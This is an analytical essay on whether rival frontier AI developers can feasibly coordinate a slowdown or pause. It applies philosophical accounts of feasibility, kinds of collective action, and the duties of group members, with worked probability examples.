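# Can AI developers act together? Judging the feasibility of collective action and the institutions it needs

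## What it means for an action by many to be feasible

Some policies for artificial intelligence (AI) work only if several competing companies carry them out. Examples include slowing the training of more capable models and adopting a common safety standard that costs money to meet. A company that adopts such a policy by itself may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, while the technology advances almost as fast as before. So each company may say, perhaps sincerely, that it cannot act alone. Someone else, such as a minister, a board member or the head of a charity, then has to decide whether the policy is worth pursuing.

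That decision depends partly on whether the policy is feasible. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) defines a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. Political philosophers have spent about two decades trying to make this idea precise, mostly for citizens and governments. Their distinctions apply just as well to companies, but we first need to define a few terms.

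A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026, the main American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi train models that score somewhat lower on general benchmarks, and some policies would need their participation too.

A collective action is what the separate actions of several agents add up to, whether or not those agents form an organisation. This definition follows the political theorist Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*. In a slowdown, the individual contributions might be each company's decision to postpone a training run. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. For example, a developer that trains at full speed while its rivals hold back gets both some of the added safety and a commercial lead. A coordination mechanism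 is any means by which agents settle who does what and learn of it, such as a rule, a meeting, a manager or a signal.

### Why feasible does not mean likely

An action can be feasible even when it is very unlikely. The standard example, which Carey (2025) quotes in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, comes from the philosopher David Estlund in 2008. You could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, but you almost certainly never will. Estlund adds that the same holds for some things that morality may require. Cancelling a training run is feasible for a chief executive who could do it with one instruction, even if she never will. If feasibility meant probability, her stubbornness could make cancelling infeasible and so release her from a duty to do it.

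An action can be possible without being feasible. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) gives the example of a person with no medical training who attempts a neurological operation. No law of logic or nature prevents him from making exactly the right movements by luck, but nobody would call the operation feasible for him. The paper compares him with a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday instead of watching his daughter play hockey. Both the operation's success and the father's attendance are very unlikely, but the father would get to the match if he tried, whereas the untrained man's patient would probably die.

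Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". This is called the conditional account, and most later work either builds on it or disputes it. The threshold for a reasonable probability is unsettled. Stemplowska assumes at least 50 per cent for the sake of argument but says the right figure may be higher or lower.

### Hard and soft constraints

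Gilabert and Lawford-Smith split the question of feasibility into two tests. An action passes the binary test only if it is compatible with every hard constraint, meaning every fact that would make success impossible. The scalar test ranks the remaining outcomes by how probable success is if the agent tries, given the soft constraints, which are facts that lower the chance of success but that people can change.

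Developers cannot all spend a larger share of their budgets on safety than the average developer does, so a rule requiring them to do so would break a hard constraint. Investors' desire for fast growth is a soft constraint on a slowdown, because it makes the slowdown less likely to last but not impossible.

Some hard constraints are temporary. In her doctoral thesis, *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, Lawford-Smith (2010) counts the limits of present technology, money and resources among them. An agreement that relies on an instrument for detecting secret training runs is infeasible until someone can build the instrument. Culture, religion and political institutions are soft constraints, even when they seem difficult to change.

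In a later article, Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes both tests as conditional probabilities. Let O be an outcome, let A be an action that some agent has among its options, and let P(O | A) be the probability of the outcome given that the agent takes the action. Then:

- O is feasible in the binary sense if and only if there is some A for which P(O | A) > 0.
- The degree to which O is feasible equals P(O | A) for the best available A, the action that gives O its greatest chance.

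The binary test is very easy to pass, since any chance above zero is enough. Lawford-Smith accepts this because she does not want to dismiss a very good outcome unless it is impossible, and she concludes that politics must rely mostly on the graded test. That seems right for AI policy too, since hardly any proposed slowdown is physically impossible.

Effort does not count against feasibility on this view. Lawford-Smith's example is a man who could perhaps save his marriage by staging his wife's favourite opera. This would take all his time and resources, but he has them, so it is one of his options. Putting all your money on black at a casino takes no effort, but the chance of doubling it is still a little under half. A developer that says a pause would cost it billions has given a reason against pausing, possibly a good one, but it has not shown that it is unable to pause, unless the cost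 exceeds everything it could raise.

Lawford-Smith also requires the outcome to be reasonably stable. Her thesis describes a group that redistributes the world's wealth by threatening nuclear attack, but the victims then retaliate and destroy the equality. Similarly, a planned year-long slowdown that collapses after two weeks has not been achieved, so a feasibility assessment should estimate the chance that it lasts the year.

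### Feasible for whom?

The tests so far don't specify who would make the attempt. Lawford-Smith's thesis has a general version and an agent-relative version. A proposal passes the general test if some agent, or set of agents, has an action or set of actions that could bring it about in the time allowed. It passes the agent-relative test for a particular agent if that agent has such an action. Suppose a surgeon needs light, and the only source is a machine that someone has to power by running ten kilometres. Any runner will do, so the general test applies. If one particular man has to run the ten kilometres to reach somebody in danger, the agent-relative test applies, because he has to be able to run that far himself.

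The distinction matters most where one party wants to change what another does. Carrot Mob was a Berlin campaign that sent a crowd of customers to a café on an agreed day, so that the extra takings would pay for more efficient appliances. Lawford-Smith distinguishes whether the café can change its appliances from whether Carrot Mob can get the café to change them. The café needs the money and has to decide to make the change, while Carrot Mob also depends on customers turning up, which it cannot decide for them.

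She handles this by taking an agent's own willingness for granted when we ask what is feasible for that agent, while treating everyone else's willingness as part of the circumstances, where it acts as a soft constraint. Her 2012 article applies this rule to emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on his willingness to lift them.

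It can similarly be feasible for the developers to all slow down but infeasible for one developer to get them all to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers would each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a slowdown if they tried, and that their chances are independent. If all five try, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Now suppose that only one of them is sure to try, and that each of the other four has a 50 per cent chance of joining and keeping to it. The chance of a complete slowdown is then 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or just under 6 per cent. By Stemplowska's provisional threshold, the slowdown is feasible for the five together but infeasible for the one.

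Real developers watch each other, so their chances of slowing down are not independent, and a credible first move might raise everyone else's. Even so, if someone can get them all to slow down, it follows that they can slow down, but the converse does not hold. And even if no single company can bring about a slowdown, a government might be able to, since it has different options.

Five rivals may also not be the sort of thing that can try. The thesis allows any "set of agents", but the 2012 article counts only individuals and organised groups as agents, not uncoordinated collections of individuals. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon spoil. If the people nearby agree to pick together, picking all the grapes is feasible. If one is willing and the rest refuse, it is not, even though there are just as many people. Only the willing group has a way to decide as a group and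 coordinate its members' actions. She wants to avoid an account on which ending world poverty is feasible merely because each country could take some action and those actions together would end it.

The stricter reading suits rival companies better, because whether they would all try is much of what is in doubt. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* includes the general objection that the conditional account, by supposing that the relevant agents try, misses the obstacles that stop them from trying. For example, a developer that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals, but expects them to carry on, may never try. Under Stemplowska's own remedy, the constrained account, feasibility depends partly on whether the agents could know what to do.

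Whether an action is feasible can depend on how much time is available. Lawford-Smith observes that citizens who have not registered cannot vote today, but that it would be odd to call their voting infeasible if registering is easy and the election is some way off. Likewise, developers with no means of coordinating this month might have one within a year if someone with the power to set it up does so.

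*The Concept of Feasibility* argues that there is no single correct verdict on whether something is feasible, because the answer depends on which facts we hold fixed. A small party that favours participatory democracy may find it infeasible given the present parliament and public opinion, which is a good reason not to spend a session seeking votes for it. It may still be feasible if opinion can change, and then a long campaign makes sense. Similarly, a slowdown in AI development might be infeasible given this year's laws and investors, but feasible if new legislation is possible. A usable judgement of feasibility therefore has to specify the agent, the period and the facts held fixed.

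### What a verdict changes

Brennan and Southwood defend the principle that "ought" implies "feasible", which means that someone ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. On this principle, if an action is infeasible, there is no obligation to do it, but there isn't a duty to refrain from it either, and often a lesser duty applies instead. If you have carelessly missed the only flight that would get you to a friend's wedding, you ought to call and apologise. Similarly, if a complete halt is infeasible for AI developers, they may have a duty to adopt a narrower measure.

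Claims about what an agent can do and what it ought to do must refer to the same agent, and the word "we" makes it easy to switch agents by mistake. Brennan and Southwood warn that people say "we ought to" while thinking of some other group, larger or smaller. An executive who says "we ought to slow down" could mean her company, the industry or humanity. The industry's ability to slow down is little evidence of what her company ought to do, and her company's inability to slow down alone does not excuse the industry.

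Critics of the principle that obligations must be feasible object that it would let an agent escape an obligation by making it infeasible. In their example, a man promises to meet a friend at six, but at five he goes into a cinema more than an hour from the meeting place. By the time the film starts he can no longer keep his promise, yet it seems perverse to excuse him. Carey, responding to a related argument, says we blame people in such cases because the right action was feasible earlier. A developer that signs contracts leaving it no room to delay a model is open to the same criticism.

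Some philosophers reject the principle altogether. Feasibility still matters when they choose between policies, because effort spent on one proposal is not available for another. Lawford-Smith weighs feasibility against how good the outcome would be and how risky the attempt is, so a policy that is unlikely to succeed can be worth trying if enough depends on it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one policy would cut a danger by half but has a 10 per cent chance of success, while another would cut it by a tenth and has a 90 per cent chance. Leaving aside the downsides of trying and failing, the expected reductions are 5 per cent and 9 per cent, so the modest policy is better. If the ambitious policy's chance rose to 20 per cent, it would be slightly better than the modest one.

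Whether a policy that needs several developers has a good chance or a negligible one depends on six tests, which are best taken in this order:

1. What kind of collective action does the policy require?
2. Who must take part, and what does each owe?
3. Do developers gain by holding back?
4. Can each developer see what the others do?
5. Which bodies could coordinate the action, and are they fit for it?
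6. Does competition law allow the agreement?

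## Deciding what kind of collective action a policy requires

Some policies require each developer to do the same thing whatever its rivals do, while others require each to adjust to its rivals and therefore to have some way of finding out what they are doing. Stemplowska draws this distinction for collective action in general, and argues that the conditional account of feasibility gives the wrong answers because it leaves the distinction out.

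### Joint, coordinated and uncoordinated action

Stemplowska uses the term "joint collective action" for cases where many people have to act, but what each has to do does not depend on what the others do. For example, visitors to St Peter's Basilica in Rome touch the right foot of a statue of St Peter, and if enough of them do, the foot will eventually wear away. No visitor needs to know when the others came or where they put their hands.

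In football, by contrast, whether a player should kick the ball forward or back depends on where her teammates are. A team that has a manager and has practised together has ways of fitting its players' moves to one another, so its play is coordinated collective action. Eleven strangers with no manager, signals or common language would need to coordinate just as much, but would have no means of doing it. Stemplowska would call their play uncoordinated. The term is slightly misleading, because it covers only actions that need coordination and lack a mechanism for it, not joint actions, which don't need coordination.

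"Joint" can mislead too. In Stemplowska's sense, companies can act jointly without ever having spoken to one another, which is nearly the opposite of what "joint action" usually means in psychology and the philosophy of action. Butterfill, in *Coordinating Joint Action*, reports that researchers mostly rely on a 2006 definition by Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, on which "two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time" to change their environment. He prefers a broader definition that includes any event grounded in the actions of two or more agents, so the movements of a shoal count if fish are agents. Goodin (2017), in *Acting in Combination*, notes that in some debates about collective action even "together" means "jointly", in the sense of intentionally coordinated. Lawyers and journalists who write about "joint limits" on AI development generally mean limits that the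 companies have agreed with one another.

### Three billion noses

Stemplowska asks us to imagine that everyone on the planet who can touch their own nose does so next Tuesday. Touching your nose is easy, so if everyone tried, they would very probably all succeed. By contrast, a football team carrying out a plan to score a goal can fail even if all the players try their hardest, because a pass may go astray or a defender may read the move. The conditional account assumes that everyone tries, so it implies that the worldwide nose-touching is more feasible than the goal, when surely the goal is more feasible.

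Stemplowska also gives the example of thinking of a bat, which anyone who tries is bound to manage. On the conditional account, it is just as feasible for three billion people to do this as for three. This example avoids an objection that a defender of the account might raise to the nose example, which is that very large numbers lower the odds even for easy actions. If each of three billion people had an independent one in a billion chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only about 5 per cent.

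The mistake would also affect which policies we choose. In Stemplowska's example of achieving world peace, the conditional account apparently implies that we should prefer everyone treating everyone else with kindness to reforming the United Nations peacekeeping force, because kindness would work if everybody tried it and the reform might not.

Stemplowska locates the problem in the supposition that all three billion strangers try to touch their noses. We know roughly what trying involves when one person decides to dance like a chicken, but we have no idea what it would involve for three billion people who cannot confer and do not know that anyone wants them to touch their noses. They would need either coordination on a huge scale or magic, and an action that depends on magic should not count as feasible. She argues that we cannot avoid the problem by denying that the strangers are an agent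 who could try, because we can redescribe the action as one for agent 1, agent 2 and so on, each of whom would succeed.

### The constrained account

Stemplowska's alternative, the constrained account, replaces the supposition that the agents try with the questions of whether they would respond to an incentive and whether they could know what to do.

Stemplowska uses incentives to distinguish a person who is unable to do something from one who is merely unwilling. A person is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get her to do it, even one that nobody could really offer, such as immortality. Sometimes a person cannot even try. Someone who has gone without sleep for long enough will eventually be unable to stay awake, whatever she is offered. Stemplowska makes an exception for conscience. If nothing would induce you to commit murder, but only because you think murder is wrong,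 you are still able to do it.

Knowledge matters because people can fail to do very easy things through ignorance. If a prisoner does not know that pressing a certain stone will open a secret passage, escape is not feasible for her, even though she could easily press the stone. Suppose we test her ability by imagining that she is offered a large reward for escaping by pressing that stone. She would pass the test, but only because she learned about the passage from the offer. Stemplowska therefore adds that the agent's knowledge must not come from the offer itself.

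For a group, the incentive becomes a set of incentives, one for each member. A collective action is feasible if there is some such set, or would be if the members did not think the action wrong, for which three conditions hold:

1. The members are likely to try to do their parts.
2. They are likely to succeed in doing them.
3. They know how to carry out the action, or at least that it needs their part, without learning this from the offer.

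The relevant likelihood is that of all the parts succeeding together, so a group's chances still multiply as they do on the conditional account. The third condition is looser for groups than for individuals because a member need not know the whole plan. A clerk who files a form because her superior told her to may be doing her part in a plan she has never heard of.

Three billion people would touch their noses if the rewards were large enough, so this action meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because they could all find out by Tuesday only through the offers themselves. The football team meets the third condition because it has practised the plan.

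Collective action can also be feasible without any mechanism for coordinating the group's members. Stemplowska thinks that ending child prostitution may be feasible in this way. The customers would have to stop, and officials would have to let children reach protection services without triggering their deportation. Everyone concerned could know their own part. She adds that they are extremely unlikely to do all this, given what some of them want.

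### What one message is worth

Stemplowska's clearest case for the knowledge condition involves only two people, who sit in separate rooms, each facing a row of 1,000 numbered buttons. They cannot communicate, but if both press the same number, they save a third person's life.

If they choose buttons at random, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing the same one. They might succeed, but only by luck, like the untrained man who attempts an operation. If one of them sends the other a note that reads "412", and the other receives and believes it, their chance of success rises to nearly 1, even though neither has become stronger, cleverer or keener to save the life.

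A reliable note helps more when there are more buttons. With *n* buttons, the chance of success without contact is 1/*n*, so the note raises it by 1 − 1/*n*.

| Buttons | Chance without contact | Added by a reliable message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | nothing |
| 2 | 50% | 50 points |
| 10 | 10% | 90 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9 points |

With two buttons, the pair reach the 50 per cent that Stemplowska provisionally requires, and she suggests that this could explain why saving the life may then seem feasible. With one button, each person presses the only button whatever the other does, so a coordinated or uncoordinated action becomes a joint one.

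Adding people lowers the chance of success much faster than adding buttons does. If *k* people must all press the same one of *n* buttons, the chance that they succeed is (1/*n*)^(*k*−1). Five developers that had to pick the same one of ten possible speeds without talking would succeed one time in 10,000. A single announcement that reached all five would help them as much as the note helps the pair.

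People don't choose at random, though. In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) responds to Stemplowska that both people would quite probably press button 1, because it stands out. Estlund makes the point in passing and still agrees that the pair are unable to save the life, but this tendency can greatly raise the chance of a match. Suppose that each presses button 1 with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random from the other 999. The chance of a match is then *q*² + (1 − *q*)²/999. This is 64 per cent if *q* is 0.8, and it passes one half once *q* reaches about 0.71. An obvious choice can therefore partly substitute for communication. Among the possible speeds for AI development, a complete halt stands out much as button 1 does, whereas "a third slower than last year" is one of countless similar options. Developers that could not talk might find it easier to converge on a halt than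 on a moderate slowdown, even though they would give up more by halting.

The two people in the example have no conflict of interest. Both want to save the life, and neither gains by pressing a different button, so the one who reads "412" has no reason to doubt it. A developer may well have reason to doubt a rival's promise to slow down.

### Does the account let in too much, or too little?

If any conceivable incentive counts, some actions that nobody will ever perform are feasible. Suppose a chief executive would cancel her company's most advanced project only in return for immortality. On the constrained account, cancelling it is feasible for her, which may seem odd because nobody can make her that offer.

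Stemplowska's reply uses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between how difficult an action is and how costly it is. Taking a friend by bicycle from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult, but not costly if you like the friend. Kissing a frog is easy but costly, because it is disgusting. Stemplowska holds that feasibility depends on difficulty. Her test case is a person who cannot normally make herself approach a spider but would do so if her child's happiness were at stake. Since raising the stakes does not give her a new ability, she could have approached the spider all along and did not think it worth it.

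By that standard, and on Lawford-Smith's view of effort, most of what a developer would have to do in a slowdown is costly but not difficult. An exception might be proving to rivals that it isn't secretly training a model, without revealing its trade secrets.

The reply helps if we want to know whom to blame, but it is much less useful for deciding which policy to pursue. Carey points out that an account based on conceivable incentives does not predict what people will do, since those incentives may not be available. He imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that appeals to human dignity will move few voters, while the expense of executions will move many. The voters could support abolition out of respect for dignity, and perhaps they deserve blame if they don't, but the campaigners should still talk about money. Carey sees no contradiction here, because one judgement is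 about what voters can be blamed for and the other is about how to campaign.

A minister judging whether developers are to blame for racing can count every conceivable incentive. If she is deciding whether to spend two years of her career on a slowdown, she should count only incentives that somebody could really offer, such as fines, subsidies or government contracts.

Estlund makes the opposite objection, that the account rules out too much. He supposes that he has no moral objection to dancing like a chicken in public but is so set against it that nothing would change his mind. Since no incentive would work and his refusal is not a matter of conscience, Stemplowska has to conclude that he is unable to dance. Estlund finds this implausible because being firmly resolved not to do something does not make a person unable to do it. Stemplowska had accepted a similar consequence in 2016, when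 she wrote that if a person wanted to do one thing more than they wanted anything else to come about, it would not be feasible for them to refrain. In *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), she keeps the main idea and maintains that Estlund's conditional account is too permissive.

Estlund accepts that his account needs exceptions for phobias and addictions, but he thinks a definition can be good despite a few exceptions. For example, we can define a compass as a device that points to magnetic north, even though nearby metal can deflect its needle.

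Estlund's objection probably matters less for companies than for people. An individual may refuse every offer, but a company's owners can usually replace an executive who does, and it is hard to think of a large company that would not agree to a delay at some price. The knowledge condition is the part of the account that could change a verdict about developers.

### Can companies that talk to one another lack the knowledge?

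Three billion people cannot confer by Tuesday, but the heads of the frontier developers can call one another this afternoon. They also respond quickly to one another's public statements. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down in a published essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). A group this small and well connected might seem always to meet the third condition.

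Stemplowska's discussion of wilful ignorance supports this. A woman who sticks her fingers in her ears to avoid hearing how to spell the Polish word for knowledge is still able to know the spelling, because she could take her fingers out, whereas an English speaker on a desert island with no books or internet is not. A developer that could learn its rivals' intentions by asking them is like the woman with her fingers in her ears, and it cannot plead ignorance.

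Estlund would go further and say that the developer knows everything relevant even before it asks. Suppose that you and I are due to play a duet, and I know that you will not turn up. I know the music, and I know that it is one part of a duet. In Estlund's view, I need to know nothing more, and I am able to play my part. Stemplowska has to answer that if I have good reason to expect you to stay away, and cannot reach you, then I don't know that anyone needs my part. Her side seems stronger when the players cannot communicate, like the people with the buttons. When they can talk, the two philosophers reach similar verdicts. A developer that knows exactly how to hold back and can call its rivals, but still doubts that they will hold back too, lacks confidence rather than knowledge.

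Communication helps companies coordinate only if they have something definite to agree on. "Slow down" is too vague for an engineering team to follow. The companies would have to settle how much slower, by what measure, from what date, and who decides that safety work has caught up. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. If the employees are right, five chief executives could talk freely and still be unable to coordinate a slowdown,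 because they would have no way to specify what each company should do.

Competition law may also prevent companies that can talk to each other from reaching an agreement. Miller reports that Amodei asked for a waiver from competition law so that rival developers could discuss limits on their pace. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that authorities could treat such an agreement as one between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. If a company's lawyers forbid its executives to discuss the subject with rivals, the executives cannot coordinate on it by telephone, even if they can on other subjects.

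A handful of companies that can call one another will seldom lack the knowledge that a simple policy requires, but they can easily lack it for a policy that they are afraid to discuss or whose details nobody has worked out.

### Four policies for developers

The table classifies four policies that people have proposed for developers or that developers might plausibly adopt.

| Policy | What each developer must learn about the others | Kind of collective action |
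|---|---|---|
| Each publishes a safety policy | Nothing | Joint |
| None trains above a fixed limit | Nothing, once the limit exists | Joint |
| All keep to a common pace and revise it as capabilities grow | How far the others have got, and what the pace now is | Coordinated if there is a procedure for revising the pace, otherwise uncoordinated |
| All pause when one finds a dangerous capability | Whether any of the others has found one | Coordinated if there is a reliable alarm, otherwise uncoordinated |

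Publishing a safety policy is the industry's closest example of a joint action that each developer can carry out on its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains, sets out extra safeguards for the company to introduce as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. Anthropic can write, publish and follow its policy without having read Google's. If outsiders wanted to compare the policies line by line, the developers would need a common template, but the action would still be joint because somebody could issue the template once.

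A fixed limit might cap the computation used in any one training run. Each developer can check its own plans against the limit, but choosing the limit is a separate step that requires coordination unless a government does it. As developers find more efficient methods, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so a limit that was strict one year may be lax the next. If somebody then has to keep adjusting the limit to match what developers have achieved, the policy has become a common pace.

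*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something closer to a common pace, with developers improving their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In the second of its three steps, as Outlook India summarises it, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. What each developer may do would depend on how capable everyone's models have become and how far safety work has progressed. The developers therefore need an agreed way to measure both, somebody with the authority to revise the pace, and a channel for announcing revisions. By the employees' account, much of that did not exist in July 2026, so the policy was uncoordinated at that time.

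If one discovery is meant to make every developer pause, they need much less information, but they need it fast. Each developer only has to know whether to pause or carry on. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of this scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure, which can work only if the public hears about the discovery. In another, the developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In a third, a single auditor evaluates several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. This version most directly supplies the missing mechanism for informing developers, because the auditor learns of every failure and can tell the others.

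In the remaining version, the law requires developers to run evaluations and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. The classification depends on how the law is drafted. If each developer has to pause only when its own model fails, the action is joint. If all developers have to pause when any developer's model fails, someone still has to alert the others.

As that example suggests, the choice of rule can change the kind of collective action required. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers measure capability on a common index and the best model in the world scores 160. Under a moving rule, nobody may train a model that scores more than 4 points above the current best, so each developer's ceiling is 164. If a rival's next model reaches 163, everyone's ceiling rises to 167, and a developer that has not heard about that model does not know its own limit. A fixed rule removes this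 problem, much as covering all the buttons but one would in the earlier example. If nobody may train a model scoring above 164 this year or above 168 next year, each developer knows its limit from the date alone, whatever its rivals do.

A fixed rule cannot respond to events. If safety researchers fall behind, or a model that scores 161 turns out to be dangerous, the schedule still permits 164. A body that could revise the schedule in an emergency would add some flexibility, but it would also bring back the need for coordination.

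Replacing a moving limit with a fixed one also does not by itself make developers willing to comply. Stemplowska's categories concern what each agent has to do, and an action can be joint in that respect while each agent's willingness depends heavily on the others. A pilgrim will touch the statue's foot whether or not she expects anyone to come after her, but a developer may refuse to stay below 164 unless it expects its rivals to do the same. Five developers might face an assurance problem, in which each would comply only if confident that the other four would. If each doubts just one of the others, none will comply, even though they all know exactly what the rule requires.

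The real situation may be harder than that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by carrying on even if the others hold back. If so, each developer would need a reason to comply beyond confidence that the others will.

A law backed by a large fine can give a developer a reason to stay below the limit whatever it thinks its rivals will do. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage while arguing that his proposals would mainly protect established companies from new ones. Even if that criticism is wrong, an American law may not bind a developer in China, so it matters a good deal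 whether the policy would still work if that developer didn't comply.

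## Counting who must take part and what each owes

Lawford-Smith opens her chapter on groups with a passage from the philosopher David Hume. Hume thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can find out what the other intends and sees that the whole project ends if he fails to do his part. He thought a thousand people could not do it, because they would struggle to agree on such a complicated plan and even more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

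There are far fewer than a thousand frontier developers, which is encouraging. But Hume's two neighbours have another advantage, since neither can hope that the meadow will get drained without him. Whether developers are in the same position depends on how many must hold back before the policy does any good.

### The four cases

Lawford-Smith gives the example of a furniture removal company whose four members stumble and drop a piano on a small child, who will die unless they lift it soon. The company ought to lift the piano, but Kewa, one of the members, cannot have a duty to lift it alone because it is too heavy for him. Lawford-Smith concludes that Kewa ought to take a share of the weight that suits his strength. In some of the four cases Lawford-Smith considers, but not all, Kewa's duty depends on what he expects of the others.

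Lifting the piano is a joint necessity case if it takes all four men. Kewa ought to do his share unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others will not do theirs. If every extra push eases the child's suffering a little, the outcome is an incremental good, and he ought to push whatever the others do.

Now suppose the company has eight members and any four can lift the piano. The outcome is then a threshold good, and each member ought to help unless he reasonably believes that enough others will. Lawford-Smith adds that he may still owe some help if it would lighten the load for the rest. If more than four people would get in each other's way, the outcome is what she calls a threshold good with harm. Each member then ought to help unless he reasonably believes that so many others will that his help would make things worse.

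Developers could face all four cases:

| Case | Example among developers | When a developer may hold off |
|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | All keep a dangerous training method secret | It reasonably believes that at least one other will publish |
| Incremental good | Each protects its own models better against theft | Never |
| Threshold good | Enough adopt one format for safety reports that customers come to expect it | It reasonably believes that enough others will adopt it |
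| Threshold good with harm | Several lend engineers to a rival that is containing a dangerous system | It reasonably believes that its engineers would only get in the way |

Because Lawford-Smith's wording uses "unless", Kewa owes his share until he has good evidence that someone else will fail. If he had to lift only when he believed the others would, he could escape his duty by refusing to believe it, even while they stood at their corners waiting for him. Under the same rule, a developer that has never looked into its rivals' intentions can't use them as an excuse.

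The four men could also create the evidence themselves by agreeing that none of them will lift. Lawford-Smith accepts that each then reasonably believes the others won't help, and so no longer owes a share, but she blames them all for making the agreement. Developers could reach the same position without agreeing to anything. Every time a chief executive tells the public that nobody can stop the race, she gives her rivals a little more reason to think that she won't stop. If we can blame people only for making an agreement, nobody is to blame for this, which seems too lenient.

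### How the odds change with the number of members

In a joint necessity case, every extra member lowers the odds. On the invented figures used earlier, five developers with an independent 90 per cent chance each would all comply with a slowdown about 59 per cent of the time. With six, the figure falls to 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If any five are enough, we can add the six ways in which exactly one developer drops out:

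0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

Being able to spare one developer therefore raises the chance of success from about even to good. The table gives the same calculation for a larger group.

| Developers | How many must comply | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All 6 | 53% |
| 6 | At least 5 | 89% |
| 12 | All 12 | 28% |
| 12 | At least 11 | 66% |
| 12 | At least 10 | 89% |

A large group is a problem mainly when the policy needs every developer to take part. A group of twelve that can succeed without two of its members does as well as a group of six that can succeed without one.

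Real developers' chances of complying are not independent. The companies watch one another and depend on some of the same investors, suppliers and governments, so one event can push several of them the same way. The chance that all six comply therefore cannot be calculated from each developer's chance alone. If each still has a 90 per cent chance of complying but they always comply or defect together, the chance that all six comply is 90 per cent. If no two ever defect on the same occasion, it falls to 40 per cent, because the six separate 10 per cent chances of defection add up to 60 per cent.

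Now suppose that the chances are independent at first and that five developers are enough, but that all five would abandon the slowdown if they saw the sixth developer defect. The chance of success is then 53 per cent again, the same as if all six were needed. A threshold makes a slowdown more robust only if the remaining members have a reason to continue after the first defection.

A coordination mechanism can raise the chance that all developers comply without making any one of them more likely to comply. Suppose that each of the six developers has a 60 per cent chance of being confident that the others will comply. A confident developer complies 95 per cent of the time, and one that is not confident never complies. If they form their expectations independently, each complies 57 per cent of the time, but all six comply only about 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose that they all rely on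 one public signal, such as a signed agreement, which has a 60 per cent chance of convincing all of them and otherwise convinces none. Each still complies 57 per cent of the time, but all six comply about 44 per cent of the time because they are confident on the same occasions.

### Does one defector undo a slowdown?

Who must take part in a slowdown depends on its purpose. If it is meant to delay the first model that exceeds some level of danger, only the fastest developer matters. Even if five companies stop training altogether, a sixth will still reach that level on its usual schedule. A slowdown for this purpose is therefore a joint necessity case among all the developers that could reach that level in the period.

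Even then, the leading developer can delay the first dangerous model by stopping alone. If it is four months ahead of the next company, the delay can last up to four months. The company in fifth place would cause no delay by stopping.

If the slowdown is meant to reduce the number of chances for an accident, each developer's restraint helps. Suppose six developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of a serious accident every year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4 per cent. If one company stops, it falls to 9.6 per cent. The slowdown is therefore an incremental good, and on Lawford-Smith's view each company owes its share whatever its rivals do. The benefit would be smaller if the company that stopped lost customers and engineers to its rivals, helping them train more models.

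A partial slowdown could even do harm. If the most careful developers hold back and a careless one takes the lead, the first very capable model may come from the company least prepared to control it. None of Lawford-Smith's four cases quite fits this, because her fourth involves too many helpers rather than too few. A developer that expects a careless rival to take the lead has a reason to carry on, not just an excuse. But to rely on that reason honestly, it would need evidence about which rival would lead and how that rival handles safety.

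Most proposals to slow down serve several of these purposes, so the belief that others will not slow down excuses a developer from only some of what it might owe. It may excuse a company for not postponing its next model, but not for weak security or hurried testing of that model, since better security and testing reduce the risk even if every rival races ahead.

### Finding the smallest coalition that would work

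*Memos for Minimal Coalitions*, a short proposal about how to prepare for a pause, offers a useful way to work out who must take part. A minimal coalition is a set of decision-makers whose agreement would be enough to make a policy hold, but only if none of them left. A policy that works with any five of six developers has six minimal coalitions, while one that works with any ten of twelve has 66. If one company refuses to take part, the policy's supporters can turn to a coalition that doesn't include it.

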